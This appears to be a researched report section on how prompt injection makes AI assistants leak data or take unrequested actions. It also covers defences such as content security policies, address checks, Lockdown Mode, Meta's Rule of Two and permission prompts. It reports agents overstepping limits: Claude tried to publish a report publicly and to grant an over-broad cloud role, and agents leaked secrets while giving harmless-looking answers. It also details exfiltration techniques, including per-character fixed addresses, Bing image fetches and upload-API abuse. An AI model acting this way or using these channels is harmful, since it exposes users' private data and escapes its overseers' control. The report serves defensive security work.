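Asking the user for permission is a safeguard only if the user can see what the assistant is about to insert. PromptArmor's *CellShock* covers a nearly identical attack on Claude for Excel, a product Anthropic was testing in November 2025. Claude asked for permission under the label "Add visualization", but the request did not show the formula. Excel's own warnings about outside connections didn't appear either, because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. PromptArmor found four other situations in which Excel gives no warning, such as when the user has marked the document as trusted. In some runs Claude looked at the cell before the picture had loaded, treated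 it as an error and put an ordinary chart over it, which removed the evidence after the data had already left.

Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full formula when the formula can cause network traffic. When PromptArmor retested the product, the warning did not always appear, and it did not show invisible Unicode characters, so even an attentive user could miss data hidden in them. PromptArmor suspects that a language model decides when to display the warning. Ordinary code could decide instead by checking the functions in each formula against a list of functions that only calculate. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, was much harder to steer, but the attack worked with Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select.

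Spreadsheets can run scripts as well as formulas. PromptArmor also found that an attacker could get ChatGPT for Google Sheets to run a script that opened a phishing pop-up. It reported this to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, received only an automated reply despite several follow-ups, and published its findings.

### Documents, slides, vector images and diagrams

Office documents and slides can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint. A briefing doesn't need macros, so the program that writes it can use a format such as .docx, which cannot hold the usual kind of macro, instead of .docm, which can. If generated code writes the whole file, a separate program should check the result for macros and embedded objects before anyone opens it.

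Documents can also link to external pictures and templates. The office program may fetch these when the user opens the file. In the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's background services followed links in generated files without the user's involvement. The program that writes the file can avoid such requests by copying approved pictures into the document and leaving out other remote resources.

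An SVG file, a common image format, describes a picture as shapes in text similar to HTML. It can contain scripts and references to remote files. A browser runs those scripts if the page includes the SVG code directly or if the user opens the file in its own tab, but not if the page loads the file as an ordinary image. A chat interface can therefore avoid running scripts in a generated drawing by loading it as an image. It can also convert the drawing to PNG, which stores only pixels, as long as the converter does not fetch remote files itself. The user cannot edit the individual shapes in a PNG.

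Models often write diagrams as text in a language such as Mermaid, which a renderer turns into SVG. Labels in the diagram may contain HTML, and a box may respond to clicks. Mermaid's strict setting encodes the HTML and disables the clicks. A diagram passes through two languages before it reaches the browser, just as a formula does in MathLive, so a check on the model's text alone can miss what the renderer produces from it. (Some renderers also fetch outside addresses, which can leak data.)

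### Output that deceives the reader

A link can be correctly encoded and harmless to the browser but still mislead the person who clicks it. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, demonstrated this with ChatGPT's page summaries. A user in Firefox asked ChatGPT to summarise a GitHub page where an attacker had added instructions. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a fake notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a live link to the attacker's site. Nothing on the screen showed that the notice came from the page.

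In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the attacker's server. A user who scans it with a phone loses the computer's protections, such as previews of link addresses, lists of blocked sites and a password manager that doesn't recognise the fake login page. Loading the image also gave the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. Permiso got the same results with an ordinary web page and points out that Firefox was not at fault.

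Permiso's screenshots and server logs are good evidence that the attack works, but its report doesn't include a success rate. OpenAI first said it could not reproduce the problem. It classified a more detailed report as not applicable and later as a duplicate, which suggests somebody had already reported something similar. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, there was no sign of a fix when Permiso published its findings.

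The attack began with a prompt injection, but it also depended on how ChatGPT presented the result. Encoding the output would not have helped, because a working link is normal in a summary. Permiso calls for clearer separation between web content and the assistant's own output. An interface could label links and pictures that come from the summarised page, and show real account notices only in a part of the screen where the model cannot write. Permiso did not test any labels, and some users would probably ignore them.

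Other assistants have displayed similar lures. *'HashJack' demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (Hurley, 2025) describes an attack by Cato Networks that put instructions after the # sign in a genuine web address. The browser does not send that part over the network, so network filters may miss it, but some AI browsers included it in the model's context. When a user asked about new services, Copilot displayed a fraudulent request to verify the account, and Gemini promoted a telephone scam. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed their products, but Google had not fixed its product when Cato published. The Hacker News reports that a misleading summary in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, could get users to approve an authorisation step. Version 0.32.0 fixed this.

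Criminals already use generated pages to deceive people without prompt injection. The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware* describes campaigns that bring victims to shared chats through paid search advertisements. Some attackers used ChatGPT's code display to build a fake error page and urge visitors to download an infected program. In shared Claude chats, attackers posed as Apple support and told readers to enter malicious commands on their computers. The links led to chatgpt.com and claude.ai, so security tools didn't flag them and visitors were more likely to trust the pages.

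### What sanitising takes away

Strict sanitising removes many of the clickable links, interactive charts and working formulas that users want. As a compromise, Google's Gemini doesn't display external images but keeps links. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* reports that when Checkmarx showed Google that a link could still leak data after a click, Google replied that a "fix is not feasible". This is understandable, since an assistant that couldn't link to its sources would be much less useful.

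Microsoft declined to treat automatic image loading in Copilot Chat as a vulnerability. It argued that the attack required several unusual steps from the user and did not work reliably, and that the product displayed warnings. Checkmarx disagrees and recommends sanitising the Markdown and adding a strict content security policy that covers images. Checkmarx's demonstration extracted a login key from a developer's working environment, so the possible damage was serious even if Microsoft was right about reliability.

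Developers can often offer active content without giving up safety by running it in isolation. An interactive chart can run its scripts in a frame that loads from a separate web address, has no access to the user's account, and has a policy that blocks network requests. The user can still move the sliders and filter the data. A chart that shows live prices or saves to the user's files needs a channel out of the frame, and the developer has to check everything that comes through it.

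In the ChatGPT flaw, the isolating frame itself worked, but MathLive's keyboard gave the preview a way around it. A developer who relies on isolation therefore has to find every channel out of the frame, including those in other people's code. Isolation also doesn't stop a fake error page from deceiving a visitor from inside its frame. For the mail briefing, a static picture of the chart would be enough, since nobody asked for sliders, and it would avoid most of these problems.

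## Links and images that leak data

A web address in an assistant's output can leak private data to a stranger even if it is correctly encoded and contains no script. The leak happens when the address contains the data and a program requests that address. Researchers have reported dozens of vulnerabilities of this kind since 2023.

### How an address carries data out

The first part of a web address names a server, and the rest tells that server what the requester wants. The server's owner decides what the rest means, so it can hold any text. Suppose the outsider in the mail-briefing example owns a server called `pictures.example` and wants last month's sales total, which is 412,000. The leak takes four steps:

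1. The outsider's e-mail steers the assistant into looking up the total and adding a picture to the briefing.
2. The model writes the total into the picture's address: `pictures.example/412000.png`.
3. A program requests that address. It may be the user's browser, an office program or a server that belongs to the assistant's vendor.
4. The outsider's server records the request in its log, where he reads the total.

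The server has the number as soon as the request arrives, so the picture doesn't have to exist. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The outsider therefore doesn't need special software to record the number.

A tool that can only read web pages can still leak data, though developers sometimes assume it is safe. The blogger dyb argues in *The Read-Only Lie* that a request to read a page also sends information out. Web software distinguishes GET requests, which ask for a page, from POST requests, which submit data, but both include an address, which can itself contain data.

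### Requests that need no click

An ordinary link leaks no data until somebody clicks it, so the user has a chance to notice a strange address first. An automatic fetch is a network request made without a click.

| What the assistant produces | What requests the address | When |
|---|---|---|
| A link in an answer | The user's browser | After a click |
| An image in an answer | The user's browser | As the answer appears |
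| A link in a chat message, with previews on | The messaging app or its servers | When the message arrives |
| An image in an e-mail | The mail program | When the user opens the message |
| A page fetch | Often the vendor's server | During the task, before the user sees an answer |

Link previews can trigger a request without the user clicking the link. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram request a linked page so they can show its title and picture. PromptArmor warns that many people now talk to AI agents through such apps, so a malicious link in an agent's message can leak data as soon as the message arrives. It found that the AI agent OpenClaw had this problem by default when used through Telegram.

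When a vendor's server makes the request, the user's employer may have no way to see it. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which reads many sources to answer a question. The user had connected the agent to Gmail, and a single crafted e-mail made it send inbox data to an attacker. The data went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so monitoring on the employer's network would have found nothing. Radware contrasts this with earlier attacks that relied on the user's browser loading an image. OpenAI fixed the flaw.

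### SearchLeak: one click and three failures

SearchLeak worked against the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot for companies, which covers the user's mail, calendar and files. The victim had to click one link. It led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious sites were unlikely to block it. Taler published the attack on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaws. The attack depended on three separate failures.

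**Copilot treated text in a link as a request.** The address of the search page has a field for the user's query, and Copilot ran whatever the field contained. Its personal version had done the same in the Reprompt attack. Taler used the field to tell Copilot to find an e-mail, replace the spaces in the e-mail's title with underscores and put the result into an image address. He was surprised that this still worked in the company version, which is supposed to have additional safeguards.

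**The browser loaded the image before sanitising finished.** Microsoft's software wrapped each answer in a code block so that the browser would display any HTML tags as plain text. However, it added the wrapper only once the answer was complete, while the browser displayed each piece as the model generated it. The browser therefore requested the image before the wrapper turned the image tag into plain text. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

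**A permitted service fetched the attacker's address.** The page's content security policy allowed images only from listed domains, which should still have prevented the leak, but the list included all of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search by image, and its servers fetch the picture from whatever address they are given. Taler's image tag therefore pointed to Bing, with the attacker's address inside Bing's address and the e-mail's title inside the attacker's address. The browser contacted Bing, which the policy allowed, and Bing contacted the attacker. A content security policy only controls requests by the browser, so it didn't block Bing's request. Tricking a server into making a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery, a technique much older than AI assistants.

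In Taler's example, the title contained a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one. Taler says the attack could also have exposed meeting details and company files, because Copilot searches everything the user has permission to see.

The attack depended on all three failures, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it, but later attackers could have used any that remained. Microsoft has not said which ones it repaired. Cato's ReLeak attack, which Microsoft patched some months later, also got Bing to fetch an image address, so the June repair apparently left at least one route through Bing.

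Taler recommends sanitising output as the browser displays it, not afterwards. For example, the software could hold back each tag until it is complete, then check it before adding it to the page. He also recommends checking the list of permitted domains for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users.

The severity ratings for SearchLeak differ. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it critical on Microsoft's own scale but medium under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), at 6.5 out of 10. The change log of a vulnerability-tracking page, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows a second analysis from 8 June, which led to a score of 7.5. The two analyses differ only on whether the victim has to do something. Microsoft judged that the victim does, which fits Taler's account better, since the victim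 has to click.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) attributes the higher score to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The Next Web reports that the database also gave 6.5, but this conflicts with the change log. A company that ranks flaws by CVSS score alone would place SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, which scored 9.3. EchoLeak required no click because its instructions were in documents that Copilot processed automatically. The ranking had little practical effect here because Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and recorded no exploitation.

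### Permitted domains that attackers could use

Microsoft had a good reason to include Bing on its list of permitted domains, and the attacker didn't own Bing. Other such lists have failed in different ways, and Willison (2026) describes several of these failures in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

In the ForcedLeak attack, researchers registered an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted domains. Salesforce's assistant then sent customer data to that domain in an image address. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a check that stops the assistant from producing links to untrusted domains. Regularly checking who owns each listed domain would also have caught the mistake.

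Superhuman, an e-mail application, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there, and a form can store data included in a web address. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an attacker's e-mail made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, some containing financial, legal or medical information, to the attacker's form. Checking the domain's ownership would not have prevented this, because Google owned it throughout. Superhuman treated the report of the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

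Google's coding tool Antigravity had a default list that included a website for recording incoming requests. Developers use the site to test software, but an attacker can open an account there too. (Permitted domains can also leak data through uploads, as researchers showed with Anthropic's Claude Cowork.)

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through a message to the user's own inbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an e-mail. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users could not change this. The message could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened it, the mail program requested those images, so data could leak even though nobody else received the message.

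An image address is too short to hold a large file, but Copilot Cowork could obtain download links that work without a login. An attacker who received such a link in an image address could download the whole file.

### Leaks that the final answer does not reveal

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a web page could make an agent leak a secret. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The user always asked it to summarise a page, which the software fetched and added to the context. The page contained an instruction to request a web address that included the user's API key, a password for programs. The researchers counted leaks by recording which requests reached the attacker's server.

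The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. The instruction asked for the key either whole or in four fragments. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

Requests reached the attacker in 423 runs, or 88.1%, which the abstract gives as about 89%. In 120 runs with harmless pages, no requests reached the attacker. About 99% of attacks succeeded when the page asked for the whole key, compared with about 77% when it asked for fragments. Sending fragments required the model to keep track of several requests, which it often failed to do.

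In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. Lan and colleagues say that safety checks on the output would miss these attacks, although they did not run such a check. They are right about any check that reads only the final answer, because the agent sent the key out in a tool call. A check on tool calls could at least have examined the address.

Splitting the key can also defeat a filter that looks for a complete secret in one request. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs with a whole key and 26.3% with fragments. For the first three requests, they report 15.8% with fragments. Under their own definition, this figure cannot be lower than the one for the first request alone, so the percentages are not reliable. The general point is still plausible, because a four-character fragment is hard to recognize as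 part of a secret.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The key was already in the context, the system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and the software passed on the page's text without removing hidden parts. But the attack used simple, undisguised instructions, and a more skilful attacker might do better. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate for any commercial assistant, whose rate could be higher or lower.

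Lan and colleagues also tested defences, with 30 runs each. A warning in the system prompt reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. A list of permitted domains blocked every leak, but the attacker's domain was not on it, so the test did not cover failures like Superhuman's. A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked every leak, but it searched for words such as "collect", which the researchers used in their own test addresses.

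With a filter for random-looking strings, the agent never tried to leak the key, which is hard to explain. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when the filter is active. But a filter that inspects finished addresses should not affect what the model writes, so we can learn little from this result about how well the filter works.

### Restricting what software may fetch

The simplest defence is to block images from outside servers. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content security policy. The assistant can still display pictures that come with the answer, such as a chart it has drawn. Data can still leak through links, previews and page fetches.

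Permitting some outside images is more convenient than blocking them all, but the developer has to know everything each permitted domain can do. SearchLeak and the Superhuman attack both exploited a function of a permitted domain other than displaying images.

Link previews are easy to switch off in some apps. According to the researcher Johann Rehberger, cited in Willison (2024), a program posting to Slack can set two options that stop Slack from previewing its links. Clicking a link can still leak data, so switching off previews only gives the user a chance to notice something odd first.

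OpenAI needed a defence that covered page fetches as well as images, because ChatGPT has to open pages to answer questions. It decided that a list of trusted sites was not enough. Many such sites have redirects, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A crawler, which finds public pages much as a search engine does, records the addresses it comes across and has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for it in the crawler's records. If the address is there, the fetch goes ahead. Otherwise, Safe Url blocks the request or warns the user.

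In the briefing example, `pictures.example/412000.png` would not match unless the crawler had already found that exact address. The rule presumably also triggers warnings for some legitimate pages, such as a document shared by a colleague through a private link.

OpenAI claims only that the rule helps prevent unnoticed leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain lies or hostile instructions. Embrace The Red adds that a check only helps where developers use it. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked it at first. The check has since become stricter, with additions around August 2025.

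Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open a web address only if the user entered it or Claude's search tool returned it. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it blocks the request even if the model follows an injected instruction to add the user's answers to an address and open it.

The developer version of the tool accepts more addresses. When Anthropic released it, Willison (2025) pointed out that it accepted any address in a user message, and many applications paste e-mails and other outside text into those messages. It also accepted addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. Developers can limit the tool to named domains, and Anthropic advised them to use it only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

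### Spelling out a secret with fixed addresses

An assistant can leak data without writing a new web address, because its choice among existing addresses also carries information. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which at the time opened addresses only exactly as it received them. The attacker sent the user an e-mail containing a different address for each letter, each digit and the space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the e-mail, found private information and opened the addresses that spelled it out. The attacker's server could then read the information from the order of the requests. OpenAI received the report on 26 September 2025 and fixed the flaw on 16 December.

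Claude had a similar problem. Until July 2026, its page-fetching tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop, with text saying that Claude had to identify its user before entering. The site had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude followed these links to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trick harder for people to discover.

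Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay Paul a reward. It closed the route by removing the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. As a result, Claude can no longer use the tool to move from one page to the next unless the address meets one of the other conditions.

A request to one of N possible addresses carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request carries about 5.2 bits. With 4,096 addresses, it carries 12. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, which is about 19.9 bits.

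| Addresses available | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 36, one per letter or digit | 5.2 | 6, at one digit each |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,000,000, one per code | 19.9 | 1 |

With 36 addresses, four requests would in theory be enough to send a six-digit code, because 36⁴ is about 1.7 million. But the model would have to convert the code into another number system, and sending one digit at a time is simpler. A set of 4,096 addresses doesn't require that conversion. The attacker can use 1,000 of them for the three-digit groups from 000 to 999, and the model opens one address for each half of the code.

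This weakness remains under OpenAI's current rule, although the attacker first has to get the addresses into the crawler's records. Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a larger website or blog probably has 36 recorded addresses already. An attacker could also prepare thousands and use the injection to tell the model what each one means, but getting a million pages recorded would be much harder.

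The two vendors' rules also differ in how easily an attacker can use a large set of pages. OpenAI's check, as the company describes it, tests only whether an address is on record. An attacker could therefore name the pages in a regular pattern and describe the pattern in a sentence, and the model could write the addresses itself. Anthropic's rule requires each address to come from the user or from a search. An attacker could perhaps get some pages into the search results, but getting thousands in would be difficult.

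### What caching and request limits change

Embrace The Red proposes two ways to make these attacks harder. The software could keep a copy of each response for a few minutes and reuse it, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would stop repeated requests from reaching the attacker's server.

Suppose the attacker has one address for each digit and the code is 447291. The attacker's server receives only one request for the digit 4, so it records five digits. Only about 15% of six-digit codes have six different digits, so this attack would miss at least one digit of most codes. Requests can also arrive in the wrong order. If the attacker receives six different digits but doesn't know their order, there are 720 possible codes.

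Radware's researchers solved the ordering problem by making a separate address for each character in each position. A six-digit code needs 60 addresses, ten for each position. The attacker can reconstruct the code whatever order the requests arrive in. Caching doesn't help against this version either, because the two 4s in 447291 have different addresses. Caching would also have been a weak defence against a site like Paul's, which can generate new addresses after every request.

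Limiting the number of requests limits how much data can leak, even if every address is different. If the assistant makes r requests in order, each to one of N possible addresses, it can send at most r × log₂ N bits. A single request to one of 4,096 possible addresses could narrow a six-digit code from a million possibilities to about 244. If the login page allowed five guesses, the attacker would then have about a 2% chance of getting in. Two requests could reveal the whole code.

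The right limit on web requests depends on the task. Summarising twelve e-mails requires none, so the software could block them all. A research agent may need to open dozens of pages, which is more than enough to leak a code or a name at one character per request. Long documents are much safer, because a 6,000-character e-mail would take 6,000 requests, which even a generous limit would stop. Leaking a 200-character download link would take 200 requests, but the link could give the attacker an entire file.

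A defence can reduce this kind of leak but never rule it out, because an agent that can choose whether to send a message can always convey one bit by sending it or staying silent (Metere, 2026, *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*). Metere therefore gives each destination a budget in bits, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the software delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

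Metere designed this approach for outgoing messages, and his scanner estimates how much hidden data a message might hold. For web requests, the software would also have to count the data conveyed by which address is requested, even when no single address looks suspicious. An attacker with several domains would get a separate budget for each unless the software also set an overall limit.

OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry data. Willison reports that the company announced it in February 2026 and later began rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones. The setting is designed to keep data from leaving even if an injection steers the model.

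## Unauthorised actions and the limits placed on them

An unauthorised action is one that an assistant's permissions allow but its user did not ask for. Suppose the mail-briefing assistant can send e-mail and the user asks only for a briefing. If the assistant sends the outsider a message, the mail server will deliver it, because the assistant logged in properly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions the agent may take there.

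Unauthorised actions are hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that when a hostile tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Some unauthorised actions involve no attacker. In one incident from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. That role would have given the recipient excessive permissions, meaning more access than the task required. An automated check stopped both actions.

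Excessive permissions increase the damage an unauthorised action can do. Removing them helps, but an attacker can still misuse a permission that the assistant needs.

### A calendar event and an approved domain

Miggo Security disclosed the Gemini calendar flaw in January 2026. If the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini would follow instructions in the attacker's invitation and copy that day's private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could often read. The Hacker News reports that the victim received a harmless answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the instructions got past several defences against malicious prompts.

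This leak required only a harmless-looking write and a company's sharing settings, without any web address, image or outgoing message. Praetorian, another security company that The Hacker News quotes, warns that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a way to leak data. To judge whether a write is harmless, a developer therefore has to find out who can read the result, and that can change long after the assistant is deployed.

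Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, had a different weakness. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one, and the machine blocks almost all network traffic. It has to permit traffic to Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, shows how an attacker could use that exception:

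1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploaded a Word document from the internet that posed as a skill. It contained instructions in white, one-point type.
3. When the user asked for an analysis, Claude followed the instructions and sent the largest file to Anthropic's upload service. It used an access key that the attacker had put in the document.
4. The file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could open it and ask Claude questions about it.

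Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with Claude Haiku, a small model, but also got Opus 4.5, a much more resistant one, to leak customer records in the same way.

Anthropic had known about the route for months. Johann Rehberger had reported it in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had closed the report. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the company acknowledged on 30 October 2025 that it should not have closed it. PromptArmor found the flaw still open when Cowork came out.

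Anthropic later put a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes on only those requests to Anthropic's servers that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check couldn't be done on the servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

More broadly, the company now thinks of each entry in its list of permitted domains as granting a capability, whereas it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations. It changed its view because an attacker can use every function that a permitted domain offers. Superhuman's leak through Google Forms fits this description too.

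### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

An attacker needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. This argument is attractive mainly because it does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid the trifecta entirely, because he does not trust products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

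The logic is sound, but each of the three elements is hard to remove from a mail assistant. The assistant needs access to a private mailbox. It could read only messages from known senders, but a colleague may forward an outsider's message or lose control of an account. The remaining option is to stop the assistant from sending data out, but Willison calls the ways in which a tool might communicate externally "almost limitless". A developer who had blocked e-mail, web requests and images would probably have thought that was enough, but data could still have leaked through the calendar event.

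The trifecta was only ever a test for theft. Other attacks on the briefing assistant need fewer ingredients:

| Harm | What the outsider needs besides his message | Would closing every outward channel prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the sales figures | Access to the figures and a way out | Yes |
| Deletion of the user's mail | Permission to delete | No |
| A payment to the outsider | Permission to pay | Only if payments count as a channel |
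| A summary with a false bank account number | Nothing | No |

In the last row, the user makes the payment himself. The assistant's permissions are irrelevant to that fraud because it only wrote the requested summary, which contained a false number.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, adapts the trifecta to cover more kinds of harm. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

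- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changing state, such as by deleting a message, making a payment or creating a calendar event. The rule therefore covers the second and third rows of the table above. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says that the agent must not work on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them.

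Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. Without A (untrustworthy input), the assistant reads only mail from trustworthy senders. Without B (access to sensitive data or systems), it runs in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Without C (changing state or communicating externally), it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third option leaves the assistant useful for ordinary mail, and it depends on the developer having found every way the assistant can change state or communicate.

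In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so it must not have property C. Meta would require the user to confirm each booking and let the assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources. This still leaves a channel open, because an assistant can leak data through its choice among fixed addresses, as happened in the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT. An attacker would first need to get his addresses into the trusted results, which makes the attack harder but still possible.

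The rule also permits an agent with A and C as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. Such an agent could still send spam or enter junk data in strangers' forms. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam or misinformation in the agent's answer.

An agent may change configuration partway through a session, for instance by browsing the internet first and then gaining access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate. A hostile web page from the browsing stage may still be in its context, so the new configuration has to block writes as well as messages. It also has to cover anything that outlasts the session, because a note saved to memory could carry private data into a later conversation in which communication is on again.

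### Narrower permissions and Lockdown Mode

Both rules apply to an assistant's capabilities as a whole. A developer can also limit each permission separately. Cowork lets the user or a company's administrators share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so no instruction can make Claude send them from inside it.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a defence that compares actions with the user's wishes would not have detected a mismatch. Anthropic concludes that only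 limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the upload or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

For the mail briefing, the assistant could have read access to the mailbox and the sales folder, write access to one folder for finished documents, and no permission to send or delete anything. But if the user then asked it to answer a supplier, it couldn't send the reply. An assistant's standing permissions have to cover every task it might receive, so they are too broad for most of the tasks it does.

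OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the capabilities that Lockdown Mode limits or turns off: live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode (in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites), live connections to other services, file downloads, and network access for code in Canvas (ChatGPT's editing window). Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so requests never leave OpenAI's network and outside servers cannot record them. These restrictions apply regardless of what the model writes.

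Lockdown Mode closes outward channels but leaves the other two parts of the trifecta in place. ChatGPT can still read a stored copy of a hostile page and repeat its false claims. OpenAI says most users do not need the setting and intends it for people such as executives and security teams, who may accept losing so many features. In company accounts, administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. Allowing an app to create calendar events may reopen the channel that Miggo found, depending on who can see the calendar.

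### Asking the user first

Many assistants ask the user to confirm an action that could do harm. Meta's rule relies on this confirmation when a task needs all three properties. Confirmation works only if the request accurately describes what will happen and the user reads and understands it.

Anthropic's records cast doubt on the first of these. The company reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

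Anthropic then directly tested people's attention to permission requests. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

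Mistakes in the test environment could not damage anything of the testers' own, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with a model that reviews actions, and that model blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the setting does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout the session.

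The same records suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste and not safety, but the users must have read the plans. An assistant that asked once about something important would probably get a better answer than one that asked fifty times. Isolating the assistant lets it ask less often. Permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic confined Claude Code's writing to the project folder and blocked the network by default.

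An attentive user can still approve a harmful action if the request is misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that Checkmarx found ways to forge or alter approval requests so that approving a harmless-looking request ran malicious code. The request from Claude for Excel that hid a formula behind the label "Add visualization" had the same effect without any forgery.

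Approving a request can do harm even when the request is accurate. Pillar Security found that an injection could make the coding tool Cursor change settings in the background, using simple commands that Cursor ran without asking the user. When the user next approved an ordinary command that Cursor had described correctly, such as listing a project's branches, the altered settings made that command run the attacker's code.

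An assistant can also ask for permission too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a downloaded project had a command in its settings file, and Claude Code read the file and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer first.

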